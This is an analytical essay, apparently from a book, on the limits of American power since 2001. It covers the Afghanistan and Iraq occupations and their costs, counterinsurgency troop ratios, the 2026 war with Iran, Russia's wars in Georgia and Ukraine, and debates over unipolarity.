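American aims in Afghanistan grew after the victory. The United States had first wanted only to destroy al-Qaeda and keep terrorists from using the country again. By April 2002 Bush was calling for an Afghan Marshall Plan, and that December Congress endorsed a "broad-based, multi-ethnic, gender-sensitive" government, according to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the office Congress created to audit the effort. An official who helped design the new Afghan army had expected American troops to leave by 2004, according to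 CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"*.

### Afghanistan from Bonn to the fall of Kabul

In December 2001 Afghan politicians met in Bonn under UN sponsorship, without the Taliban, and chose Hamid Karzai as interim leader. Warlords who had helped win the war took control of much of the countryside. The Taliban regrouped in Pakistan, and by 2006 they were fighting large battles in southern Afghanistan.

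In a December 2009 speech, President Obama announced that he was sending another 30,000 troops to Afghanistan, which would bring the American total there to about 100,000. He also said that troops would start coming home in July 2011. The surge pushed the Taliban out of parts of Helmand and Kandahar provinces, but they came back as the Americans left.

The Trump administration made a deal with the Taliban at Doha in February 2020. The United States promised to withdraw all its forces within fourteen months. The Taliban promised to keep al-Qaeda from using Afghan soil against the United States and to open talks with the Afghan government, which had no part in the Doha negotiations. President Biden completed the withdrawal a few months after the deadline.

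Afghan soldiers depended on American aircraft, contractors and intelligence, and the withdrawal destroyed their morale. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August 2021 without a fight. Nine days later President Ashraf Ghani fled by helicopter and the Taliban entered Kabul. Biden had said the government had 300,000 soldiers and police. Khalid Payenda, who had been acting finance minister, thought the real number was 40,000 or 50,000 at best. The rest were "ghosts", invented names that let corrupt officers collect extra salaries.

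### Iraq from the disbanded army to Islamic State

In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American administrator of Iraq, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Close to 400,000 soldiers lost their positions, and many still had their weapons. Bremer argued that the army had already gone home, and that recalling its mostly Sunni officers would have turned the Shia majority and the Kurds against the occupation. His political concern was reasonable, but he had no other work for these men and agreed to pay them stipends only after a month of protests. Some of the officers joined the insurgency, and a few later commanded forces for Islamic State.

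By 2006 Sunni and Shia militias were fighting a civil war. In January 2007 Bush announced a surge of about 30,000 troops, and General David Petraeus moved soldiers from large bases into the neighbourhoods of Baghdad. Sunni tribes in the west had already begun to turn against al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and the Americans put about 100,000 mostly Sunni fighters on their payroll. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies reported deaths, recorded about 29,000 civilian deaths in 2006 and 10,000 in 2008.

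Bush hoped that the calm would let Iraq's leaders agree to share power. The Shia prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, found permanent jobs for only some of the Sunni fighters. The last American combat units left in December 2011, and the next day his government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice president.

In June 2014 Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. It had perhaps 1,500 fighters there, against a garrison that was officially many times larger. American aircraft and advisers returned to Iraq that summer, but Iraqi forces did not retake the city until July 2017.

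Iraq ended less badly than Afghanistan. The Baath Party never regained power, and Iraqis have voted in regular elections since 2005. But prime ministers have generally needed Iran's acceptance as well as Washington's, which gave Iran a say in Iraq's government that the Bush administration had not intended.

### Deaths and costs

Brown University's Costs of War project estimates in *Human and Budgetary Costs to Date of the U.S. War in Afghanistan* that the war, including operations in Pakistan, had cost $2.313 trillion by 2022 and directly killed 243,000 people. The dollar figure excludes future veterans' care and future interest on the money borrowed. SIGAR's total is much smaller, at $763 billion for the fighting and $144.7 billion for reconstruction. The totals differ mainly because Costs of War also counts interest already paid, veterans' care to date and part of the growth in the Pentagon's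 regular budget.

An April 2021 estimate from the project, reproduced by the Afghan Studies Center (2021), puts the dead at 71,344 civilians, 78,314 soldiers and police on the government side, 84,191 opposition fighters and 2,442 American service members. The Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’* has lower figures of 48,000 civilians and 66,000 Afghan troops, mostly because it leaves out Pakistan.

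The project counts more than half a million dead in Iraq and Syria together. It expects those wars to cost $2.89 trillion by 2050, including veterans' care, Army Times (2023) reported. Almost 4,500 American service members died in Iraq. Stuart Bowen, the inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction, concluded in 2013 that the United States had spent about $60 billion on rebuilding and wasted at least $8 billion of it. SIGAR estimated waste, fraud and abuse in Afghanistan at between $26 billion and $29 billion.

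The cost of $2.3 trillion over twenty years was enormous, but it was about 0.7 percent of American output over that period, too little to support the theory that such wars ruin great powers.

### Destroying an army and governing a country

Aircraft can find an army's bases, vehicles and headquarters, and an army that loses enough of them stops fighting as an army. But a government needs ordinary people to pay taxes, bring their disputes to its courts and report anyone burying a bomb beside the road. A villager who makes such a report needs to believe that the government will still be there next year. American bombing could not give villagers that confidence. Soldiers, police and officials might have, if they had stayed in the village and known its people. AI may one day do some of this work.

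Most American soldiers and civilians left Afghanistan after a year or less, and their replacements knew little about what had already failed, as Sopko (2020), then the inspector general, told Congress. Few stayed long enough to know the local people, and Afghan allies took advantage of this. Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, got the coalition to attack people he wanted out of the way. "He claimed they were all Taliban, and we believed him," said Nick Carter, a British general who served several tours. According to Carter, this drove people to join the insurgents.

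American officials also set up formal courts on the Western model they knew from home, although most Afghans settled disputes through their communities. The courts were slow and corrupt, and a woman who sought their help after fleeing a violent husband could be charged with sex outside marriage. After the Pentagon began to treat money as a "weapons system" in 2009, commanders often won credit for how much development money they spent, with little attention to what it achieved.

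### Too few troops for the population

The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual recommends at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so the rule gives

25,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 500,000.

General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, had told senators a month before the invasion that Iraq would take "several hundred thousand" soldiers. Paul Wolfowitz, by then deputy defense secretary, called that estimate "wildly off the mark". The table compares the rule with rounded figures for foreign troops in four occupations.

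| Occupation | Population | Foreign troops | Per 1,000 people | Total the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, May 1945 | 17 million | 1,600,000 | 94 | 340,000 |
| Japan, end of 1945 | 72 million | 350,000 | 5 | 1,440,000 |
| Afghanistan, 2002 | 21 million | 15,000 | 0.7 | 420,000 |
| Iraq, mid-2003 | 25 million | 173,000 | 7 | 500,000 |
| Iraq, late 2007 | 28 million | 180,000 | 6 | 560,000 |
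| Afghanistan, 2011 | 29 million | 140,000 | 5 | 580,000 |

Local forces also count towards the total. Adding about 440,000 Iraqi soldiers and police raises the ratio for late 2007 to about 22 per 1,000 people, and adding 300,000 Afghans raises the 2011 ratio to about 15. But the counts of local forces came from payrolls. Afghanistan had about 37 million people by 2021, so the 300,000 Biden cited would have meant eight per 1,000, but if Payenda was right, the true figure was a little over one.

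Japan shows that the rule does not always hold. American troops were as sparse there as they later were in Afghanistan, yet they met almost no violence. The emperor had ordered his people to surrender, and Japan's ministries, police and courts kept working under American direction. An occupier needs few soldiers when it can give orders to a working state. Bremer dismantled a large part of Iraq's state, and Afghanistan had hardly any state to take over.

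### Safe havens and unreliable allies

The Taliban's leaders lived in Pakistan, where more troops inside Afghanistan would not have reached them. Pakistan's army wanted a government in Kabul that would not side with India, and it tolerated or helped the Taliban while taking American aid. Washington could not press Pakistan very hard, because for much of the war most supplies for American troops came through Pakistani ports and roads, and because Pakistan had nuclear weapons. In Iraq, foreign fighters came in through Syria, and Iran armed Shia militias. In 2019 the Pentagon blamed Iranian-backed fighters for at least 603 American deaths there.

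The governments that Washington protected also had their own aims. In July 2010 Afghan police arrested Mohammad Zia Salehi, an aide to President Karzai, after a wiretap recorded him asking for a bribe. Karzai had him released within hours. The New York Times reported that Salehi was also on the CIA's payroll. That same year Kabul Bank, which handled army and police salaries, nearly collapsed after insiders stole about $982 million. A brother of Karzai and a brother of his vice president were among the main beneficiaries.

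In 2020 foreign grants covered about three-quarters of Afghan public spending. Donors could not easily use this money to get their way, because cutting it off would probably have brought the Taliban back, and Afghan leaders knew that Washington wanted to avoid this. SIGAR found that Ghani's government did not believe the Americans would leave, and so it made few preparations for fighting without them.

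Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, was a stark example of the problem. He kept order with American weapons and money, but human rights groups accused his men of torture and murder. Keeping him in his post drove recruits to the Taliban, but removing him would have endangered a province that was very important to the war.

### Patience at home

The Republicans lost Congress in 2006 largely because of Iraq. When Obama announced his Afghan surge, he also announced a withdrawal date, partly to hold his party together. Afghans could take that date into account when deciding whom to support. Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Kabul, told the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction that the United States was not beaten but had simply run out of political will.

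The United States stayed in Afghanistan for twenty years, which is patient by the standards of elected governments, but the Taliban could wait longer because they lived there. Losing Afghanistan did Americans little direct harm, which made staying hard to justify and leaving easier to accept.

### Whether better decisions could have worked

SIGAR concluded that the mission in Afghanistan had promised stability and democracy and "delivered neither". It found that corrupt and abusive allies had strengthened the insurgency, aid had fed corruption, and the Americans had built an army on their own model that could not run without them. It also suggests that Washington's goals may have been unachievable with any strategy or amount of money. When the report came out, the acting inspector general, Gene Aloise, told reporters that "a lot of people knew this wasn't working," according to Defense One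 (2025).

Several of the former officials SIGAR interviewed blamed particular decisions. Douglas Lute, who coordinated both wars from the White House, thought excluding the Taliban from the Bonn conference "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. Neumann replied that the Taliban looked finished in 2002, so inviting them would have required seeing years ahead. David Barno, who commanded in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005, thought the war there might have gone very differently without the invasion of Iraq, which diverted drones, special forces and attention. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network doubted this, because the Americans already in Afghanistan were doing harm and a larger number might have done more harm.

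Others thought the mistake was leaving Afghanistan. Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID in the early years of the war, said a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as in Japan or South Korea. But Japan had no insurgency trying to overthrow its government. By 2021 the Taliban held more territory than at any time since 2001, and they had largely stopped attacking American troops because of the Doha agreement. If Biden had broken the agreement by keeping a small force there, it would have been back at war.

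Germany and Japan are the best evidence that occupation can work. American occupiers helped write Japan's constitution, and both countries became stable democracies and allies. But SIGAR argues that they were modern industrial societies that needed rebuilding, whereas Afghanistan had never had many of the institutions Washington wanted. This argument applies less well to Iraq, which had oil, engineers and a large civil service. Unlike Iraq, however, Germany and Japan had surrendered after total defeat, had no neighbour sheltering insurgents, and feared the Soviet Union more than they resented the Americans.

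The political scientists Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro concluded that the surge in Iraq helped to reduce violence, but only because Sunni tribes also changed sides. A better strategy could therefore save many lives when local partners were willing, but it could not make Maliki share power with the Sunnis who had just stopped fighting him.

Better choices, above all keeping much of the Iraqi army together, would probably have spared Iraq the worst of its civil war. In Afghanistan, a deal with the Taliban in 2002 might have prevented the insurgency, but it would have let the Taliban help decide who governed, which the United States had invaded to prevent.

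SIGAR is right that every foreign power has failed to reshape Afghanistan, but the history is a little misleading because Britain did gain some control by limiting its aims. In 1880 it withdrew its army from Kabul, left a ruthless Afghan emir in charge and paid him a subsidy, and for almost forty years it controlled Afghan foreign policy.

### Iran, a war without occupation

In June 2025 the United States joined an Israeli air campaign against Iran for one night. American bombers dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the uranium enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran reportedly had highly enriched uranium in an underground site that the bombs did not damage, and it kept international inspectors out of the places the Americans had hit.

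On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Sullivan (2026) recounts in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* that Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring it could never have a nuclear weapon. His administration also wanted regime change. Occupying Iran was never realistic. The country has about 90 million people, so the army's rule calls for 1.8 million troops, but the entire American military has about 1.3 million on active duty.

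Iran's clerics replaced Khamenei with his son Mojtaba. By August the leadership was "increasingly dominated by military men", according to Business Standard's *Six months of war* (2026). The attackers had changed Iran's rulers but could not choose the successors.

In response, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. This caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. The US Navy could cross any ocean unopposed and blockade Iran's ports, but it could not make a strait beside the Iranian coast safe for tankers. The strait lies in what Posen called the contested zone.

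In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). They gave themselves 60 days to end the war and settle the nuclear question (WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026)). Attacks on ships resumed within weeks, and on 11 July Holland and Alashray reported that Trump had given up on the truce (*Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* (2026)). The deadline passed in August without a settlement.

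Three days after that report, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". That was too strong, since Iran had lost its leader and there was no peace. But the war was also hurting the United States. The Pentagon put spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, and military leaders warned that stocks of weapons had fallen to dangerous levels, according to The Week's *Iran* (2026). High fuel prices contributed to the Republicans losing Congress that month. Trump then said new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in talks, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026).

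In early December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still striking each other, though less intensely than in the spring. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) lists six incidents involving tankers near the strait in three days, at least five of them attacks. Iran was still firing missiles and drones at ships and American forces, so Trump had not achieved his aim of destroying its missile capability. Iran had not built a bomb, but it had not accepted a final agreement that would stop it from building one. American officials expected the blockade to force concessions soon, and it may, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said "the ball is entirely in the Americans' court".

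## Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine

Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 and to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, but it was too weak to stop either. By 2008 it was strong enough to invade Georgia, which hoped to join NATO, and in 2022 its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began the largest war in Europe since 1945. No American president was willing to fight a nuclear power over countries the United States had never promised to defend.

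### Collapse and recovery

Russian output fell by almost two-fifths between 1991 and the end of 1998, according to the Hoover Institution. The armed forces shrank faster. *The Revival of the Russian Military* (Trenin 2016) reports that Moscow's forces fell from five million people in 1988 to one million in 1994, and its military spending from about $246 billion to $14 billion. When President Yeltsin sent the army to crush separatists in Chechnya in 1994, his generals could muster only 65,000 troops.

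Oil paid for much of Russia's recovery. A barrel of Russian crude sold for less than $9 in June 1998 and $138 at its peak in 2008. *A Tale of Two Crises* (Berglöf, Plekhanov and Rousso, 2009) puts real output growth from 1999 to 2008 at 82 percent, while The Moscow Times (2019) puts it at 94 percent. In dollars, the economy grew from $210 billion to $1.8 trillion, or from about 2 percent of American output to 12 percent, mostly because of commodity prices and a stronger rouble. The government repaid most of its foreign debt and built up the world's third-largest currency reserves, so the West could no longer put pressure on it by withholding loans. But Russia had also become more dependent on oil and gas, which brought in 68 percent of its export earnings, up from almost half before the 1998 crisis.

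### Munich and Bucharest

President Putin criticized American predominance at a security conference in Munich in February 2007, defining a unipolar world as "one center of authority, one center of force, one center of decision-making" (Putin, 2007, *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*). This definition is closer to Bostrom's singleton than to what political scientists mean by unipolarity. Putin called such a world unacceptable and also impossible, saying no country had the resources for it. He also called NATO's expansion a "serious provocation". Ten formerly communist countries had joined the alliance since 1999, including three former Soviet republics on the Baltic. Defense Secretary Robert Gates replied the next day that one Cold War had been quite enough, and American policy did not change.

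At NATO's summit in Bucharest in April 2008, President Bush wanted to give Ukraine and Georgia Membership Action Plans, which prepare a country to join. Germany and France refused, partly because they feared Russia's reaction. The leaders withheld the plans but declared, without setting a date, that "these countries will become members of NATO" (Civil.ge, *What NATO Summit Declaration Says on Georgia*). The promise alarmed Moscow but protected neither country, since NATO defends only its members.

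### Five days in Georgia

South Ossetia and Abkhazia had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s and depended on Russia. On the night of 7 August 2008, after weeks of skirmishes, Georgian artillery shelled Tskhinvali, South Ossetia's main town. Russian troops pushed the Georgians back, advanced deep into Georgia and stopped short of the capital, Tbilisi. About 850 people died and more than 100,000 fled.

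The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Conflict in Georgia (2009), which the European Union set up, blamed both sides. It found no adequate evidence for Georgia's claim that a large Russian force had invaded first, and judged Georgia's shelling illegal. It also found that Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers in South Ossetia, but that most of its military action beyond that region was illegal.

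Bush's advisers considered bombing the tunnel through which Russian troops were arriving but decided against it, according to History News Network's *U.S. pondered military use in Georgia*. The United States flew home a Georgian brigade serving in Iraq, but it had trained to fight insurgents and made little difference. The French president negotiated a ceasefire, and an American destroyer brought humanitarian supplies ten days later. Washington also froze a nuclear energy agreement with Russia and stopped supporting its bid to join the World Trade Organization. Brookings' *George W. Bush Was Tough on Russia? Give Me a Break* found no sign that any of this affected Putin's decisions.

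Russia recognised the two regions as independent and kept troops in both. Georgia has still not joined NATO. President Obama soon sought a "reset" with Moscow, revived the nuclear agreement, and supported Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2012.

### Crimea, the Donbas and Syria

In November 2013 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, abandoned a trade agreement with the European Union under Russian pressure. Mass protests followed, and he fled in February 2014 after police had shot dozens of demonstrators. Within days Russian soldiers in unmarked uniforms seized Crimea, and in March Putin annexed it. Russia then armed separatists in the Donbas, Ukraine's industrial east, and sent in regular troops that August when the separatists were losing. The National Interest's *Can America Adapt to the Multipolar Age?* describes Russia as generally preferring to act just below the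 threshold that would trigger American alliance commitments, though the United States had no such commitment to Ukraine.

Obama froze the assets of people close to Putin, and later restricted lending to Russian state banks and the sale of oil technology. The European Union also imposed sanctions, and went further after a Russian missile fired from separatist territory destroyed a Malaysian airliner in July 2014. The IMF estimated that sanctions and Russia's retaliation would at first cost Russia 1 to 1.5 percent of its output, less than it lost from that year's fall in oil prices. Obama refused to send Ukraine weapons, reasoning that Ukraine mattered far more to Russia than to the United States. The sanctions may have discouraged Russia from going further in 2014, but they did not get Crimea back. In 2015 European energy companies agreed to help build another gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

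In September 2015 Russia began bombing rebels in Syria to save President Bashar al-Assad, whom Obama had told to step aside four years earlier. Washington and Moscow agreed on rules to keep their aircraft from colliding. Obama predicted a quagmire, but a fairly small Russian force, with Iranian help, kept Assad in power for nine more years. When rebels advanced on Damascus in late 2024, Russia was tied down in Ukraine and did little for him.

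### The invasion of February 2022

American intelligence discovered Russia's invasion plan months in advance. President Biden published much of it, sent the CIA director to warn Putin, and threatened sanctions on an unprecedented scale, but he also said that American troops would not fight in Ukraine. Russia demanded that NATO rule out further enlargement and withdraw forces from its eastern members. Washington refused but offered talks on missiles and military exercises. On 24 February more than 150,000 Russian troops invaded.

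The threats had failed, but American help made a large difference once the war began. Washington had warned Ukraine that Russian paratroopers would try to seize an airfield near Kyiv, and Ukrainian troops kept them from using it to fly in reinforcements. By early April Russia had retreated from the capital. That summer the United States supplied guided rockets with a range of about 80 kilometres and intelligence on where to aim them. Russia had to move its ammunition depots back, and its artillery, which had been winning the war in the east, fired less. By November Ukraine had retaken about half the land it had lost since February. A counteroffensive in 2023 failed against deep Russian minefields, and afterwards Russia slowly advanced.

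By January 2025 the United States had given Ukraine about $66 billion in military aid, a fifteenth of what it spent on its own forces in 2024 alone. President Trump stopped most new donations and instead sold weapons to European governments for Ukraine. In March 2025, after an argument with President Zelensky in the Oval Office, he cut off arms and intelligence to Ukraine for about a week. Ukraine then accepted his proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Russia did not, and Trump had no comparable way to pressure it because it did not rely on American arms or intelligence.

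### Frozen reserves and a growing economy

Within days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's $630 billion in reserves. A central bank keeps most of its foreign currency as bonds and deposits at institutions abroad. If those institutions refuse its instructions, it still owns the money but cannot spend it. Russia could still use its gold, which was in its own vaults, and its Chinese yuan.

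Only about $5 billion of the frozen Russian money was in the United States. Roughly two-thirds was at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium, so the freeze depended on Europe. Giving the money to Ukraine proved harder than freezing it. Belgium feared having to repay it if Russia won in court, and in December 2025 European leaders failed to agree on a loan backed by the assets and decided to borrow €90 billion instead.

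In April 2022 the IMF forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year and 2.3 percent the next, which would have left output about 11 percent below its 2021 level. Instead, output fell by less than 2 percent in 2022 and grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years. Russia's central bank had stopped a run on the banks by doubling interest rates and restricting withdrawals of foreign currency. Energy prices jumped, and Europe kept buying Russian oil and gas for most of 2022. Russia's surplus on trade and other current payments that year was about $230 billion, equal to most of the foreign reserves that sanctions had frozen.

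The growth figures overstate the health of Russia's economy, because a tank counts as output even if it is destroyed a week later. Labour became scarce, the central bank raised interest rates to 21 percent in 2024, and growth fell to about 1 percent in 2025. The sanctions made Russia poorer than it would have been, but they did not stop it paying for the war. In 2026 the American decision to go to war with Iran helped Russia fund its own war. As Gvalia and Lebanidze point out, the war with Iran raised energy prices and brought Moscow a windfall.

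### Russia's suppliers and the countries that stayed out

China bought Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools, microchips and drone parts, while denying that it supplied weapons. Iran provided attack drones from 2022 and helped Russia build its own. North Korea sent millions of shells and, in late 2024, more than 10,000 soldiers. Washington had little left to threaten Iran and North Korea with, since it had already cut both off from most trade. It sanctioned some Chinese companies but avoided the large Chinese banks, whose exclusion from the dollar system would have hurt the world economy.

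In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only about 40, mostly rich American allies, imposed sanctions. India, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and even Turkey, a NATO member, kept trading with Russia. India had bought hardly any Russian oil before the war, but within about a year Russia was supplying more than a third of its oil imports, at a discount. Biden tolerated this because removing Russian oil from the market would have raised fuel prices for Americans. Many of these governments thought the invasion was wrong but saw no reason to accept economic losses over a European war, and some remembered the American invasion of Iraq.

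### Nuclear threats

On the day of the invasion Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen". Three days later he publicly put his nuclear forces on higher alert. The most dangerous moment probably came that autumn, when Ukraine threatened to trap a Russian army near Kherson. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon if that happened as high as 50 percent. American officials privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences, and the leaders of China and India spoke against nuclear use. In November the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro.

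Russia's nuclear threats affected what the West was willing to do. Biden refused to enforce a no-fly zone because American pilots would have had to shoot down Russian ones. He also held back tanks, F-16 fighters and longer-range missiles for months or years before approving them, and did not let Ukraine fire those missiles deep into Russia until November 2024. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of these approvals, or to Ukraine's invasion of its Kursk region in August 2024. Critics conclude that Biden was too frightened, and that the delays gave Russia the winter of 2022 to lay its minefields. His defenders answer that Russia may have tolerated the weapons because they came gradually. The critics seem right about tanks, which posed no threat to Russia's survival, but nobody can know what a faster pace would have risked.

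Deterrence also restrained Russia. Almost all of Ukraine's Western weapons passed through Poland and Romania, and Russia did not bomb the depots there.

### The war and the talks in late 2026

Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, but the front moved little in 2026. Ukraine's army chief said in December that Russia had taken about 1,700 square kilometres during the year (Vivdych 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*), while Russia claimed 6,500. Even the Russian figure is about 1 percent of the country. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judged it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. But Russia was stepping up its air attacks, and in early December it struck Kyiv in daylight three days in a row, according to Bern (2026), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*.

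Ukraine was bombing Russian refineries. Hill (2026), in the strongly pro-Ukrainian newsletter *Ukraine Update*, writes that Trump asked Ukraine to stop in September and again in October. Ukraine paused for two weeks in the second half of October, then resumed. By late November Russia, one of the world's largest oil producers, was importing fuel.

American envoys brought Russia and Ukraine together in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. The two sides agreed on a large prisoner exchange but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). Russia wanted the rest of the Donetsk region, which its army had not managed to take, a demand that Zoria (2026) calls unchanged in *Day one in Abu Dhabi*. On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another round before the new year. Britain and France had accused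 Moscow of "blatant stalling tactics", and Senator Chris Coons left a briefing with the impression that Trump's envoys "don't have a plan", as Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Zelensky intends to ask the new Congress, which Democrats will control from January, for more weapons, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says No New Ukraine Peace Talks Are Planned Before New Year*.

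### Who or what caused the war

John Mearsheimer, who had wanted Washington to slow China's growth, blames the West for the conflict with Russia. In a 2014 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that Russia had reacted as any great power would to a hostile alliance moving towards its border, and asked how Americans would feel about a Chinese alliance that included Canada and Mexico. There is good evidence that Russians cared about NATO's expansion. In 2008 William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, warned that Ukraine joining NATO was "the brightest of all redlines" for the Russian elite, not only Putin.

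At Munich Putin had also accused the West of breaking its word on NATO expansion. In February 1990 Secretary of State Baker suggested to Gorbachev that NATO would not move "one inch" eastward if a united Germany stayed in it. But the two men were discussing Germany, and the treaty their governments signed that September restricted only the troops in eastern Germany. Russian leaders had some reason to feel misled but no legal claim.

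Mearsheimer's explanation fits the timing poorly. Ukraine was legally non-aligned when Russia took Crimea in 2014, and dropped that status only afterwards. He replies that Moscow saw Yanukovych's fall as a Western-backed coup that would soon end Ukraine's neutrality and threaten Russia's naval base in Crimea. That is plausible for 2014, but by 2022 Ukraine was hardly closer to NATO membership than it had been at the Bucharest summit. Putin also did not attack Finland when it joined NATO in 2023, although its accession more than doubled the alliance's border with Russia.

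Other scholars think Putin wanted Ukraine itself. In a 2021 essay he wrote that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. In September 2022 he annexed four more Ukrainian regions, which was not necessary to keep Ukraine out of NATO. The political scientists Robert Person and Michael McFaul argue that he feared a successful democracy next door, which Russians might want to copy. The crisis of 2013 began over a European trade agreement, not over NATO. However, Putin accepted a democratic revolution in Armenia in 2018, after which the new leaders kept their alliance with Russia. This suggests that he minded losing influence more than he minded democracy.

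NATO's enlargement embittered Russia, and the alliance's 2008 promise at Bucharest that Georgia and Ukraine would become members was a blunder. Both help to explain the war in Georgia. The attempt to take Kyiv fits better with a wish to rule Ukraine, and a more modest American policy might not have prevented it.

### American weakness or Russian limits

The war has gone badly for Putin. British officials estimated that more than a million Russian soldiers had been killed or wounded by mid-2025. Russia has become dependent on China, Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, and most of Ukraine is still independent. The United States helped bring this about without losing any troops in combat. Russia in 2026 is far too weak to conquer its neighbours at will, and its army has spent years fighting over towns within a day's drive of the Russian border.

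American power also had limits, despite Russia's failures. The United States could not deter an invasion that it saw coming, or end the war afterwards, although it led a coalition with about half the world's output at market exchange rates. Russia has held Crimea for more than twelve years, whereas Serbia gave up Kosovo after 78 days of bombing. American deterrence was much more successful where the United States had promised to fight. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have small armies, Russian-speaking minorities and long borders with Russia or its ally Belarus, yet Russia has not invaded any of them since they joined NATO in 2004.

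## How much of the American lead remained in 2026

In 2026 scholars of international politics still disagreed about whether the world had one great power, two or several. None of the main participants thinks another country has overtaken the United States or denies that its lead has shrunk since the 1990s. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth expected the United States to spend more on defence the following year than the next 15 to 20 countries combined. In 2024, according to SIPRI, it outspent the next nine combined. That is still an enormous margin, and four of the nine (Germany, Britain, France and Japan) are American allies.

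The American public is gloomier than the scholars. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) found that most Americans thought their country's global power was declining, and nearly two-thirds thought China was at least as powerful as the United States.

The scholars disagree about which resources matter and how close to the leader a state must come to count as a great power.

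### One superpower and one candidate

Brooks and Wohlforth proposed tracking change by sorting states into four ranks instead of counting poles. The highest is a superpower, which can use every kind of power anywhere in the world, and the lowest is an ordinary great power, which cannot. A great power becomes an "emerging potential superpower" when its economy is, or soon will be, large enough to support a bid for superpower status. It becomes a "potential superpower" when it also has the technology, and a superpower when it has built the weapons and learned to use them together. In 2016 they classed China as the only emerging potential superpower.

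They judged technology by results more than by effort. China's spending on research and development rose from $25 billion in 2000 to more than $200 billion in 2011, and its universities awarded almost as many science and engineering doctorates a year as American ones. But research can fail, and doctorates vary in quality. A better sign is what foreigners pay to use a country's patents and other intellectual property, because companies rarely pay for inventions they can't use. In the early 2010s the United States earned about $105 billion a year from these payments and China less than $1 billion.

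By 2021 American royalty earnings had reached $125 billion and Chinese earnings almost $12 billion. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth used these figures in *The Myth of Multipolarity* as evidence of how far behind China remained. But China's earnings had risen from under a hundredth of the American level to nearly a tenth in less than a decade, which is also evidence that it was catching up fast. Royalties also don't measure technology that a company keeps for itself. BYD earns no royalties when it puts its own batteries in its own cars, even if those cars take sales from General Motors.

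A 2023 comparison of military reach covered 13 categories of equipment a country needs for what Posen called command of the commons, including nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American total in eight categories. It had more than a third in only two, military satellites and the combined category of cruisers and destroyers. Quality widened the gap, because the American navy could track China's noisy nuclear submarines in deep water, while China could not track the American ones.

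Equipment is a better guide to military strength than a single year's budget, because a government can change its budget quickly but needs decades to build a fleet. Between 2000 and 2014 the United States spent $8.7 trillion on defence and China $1.5 trillion. In the 1930s Germany went from being largely disarmed to being able to conquer most of Europe within a few years, but a modern combat aircraft takes 15 to 20 years to develop. If China decided in 2026 to match American forces around the world, much of the result would not appear until the 2040s.

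Brooks and Wohlforth wrote that mass-producing good jet engines and building quiet nuclear submarines would show China was catching up. China has since begun to fit its J-20 stealth fighters with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. Its submarines are probably still noisier than American ones.

They also think that GDP overstates China's economic strength, because it counts a factory's output but not the pollution it causes, and measures a year's production rather than the wealth a country has built up. They prefer a United Nations estimate of "inclusive wealth", which puts a price on machines and buildings, people's skills and health, and natural resources. By that estimate, the United States had $144 trillion in 2010 and China had $32 trillion, or 22 percent as much. China's output at market exchange rates was already 40 percent of America's that year. But the estimate is old, and pricing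 a population's skills involves a lot of guesswork.

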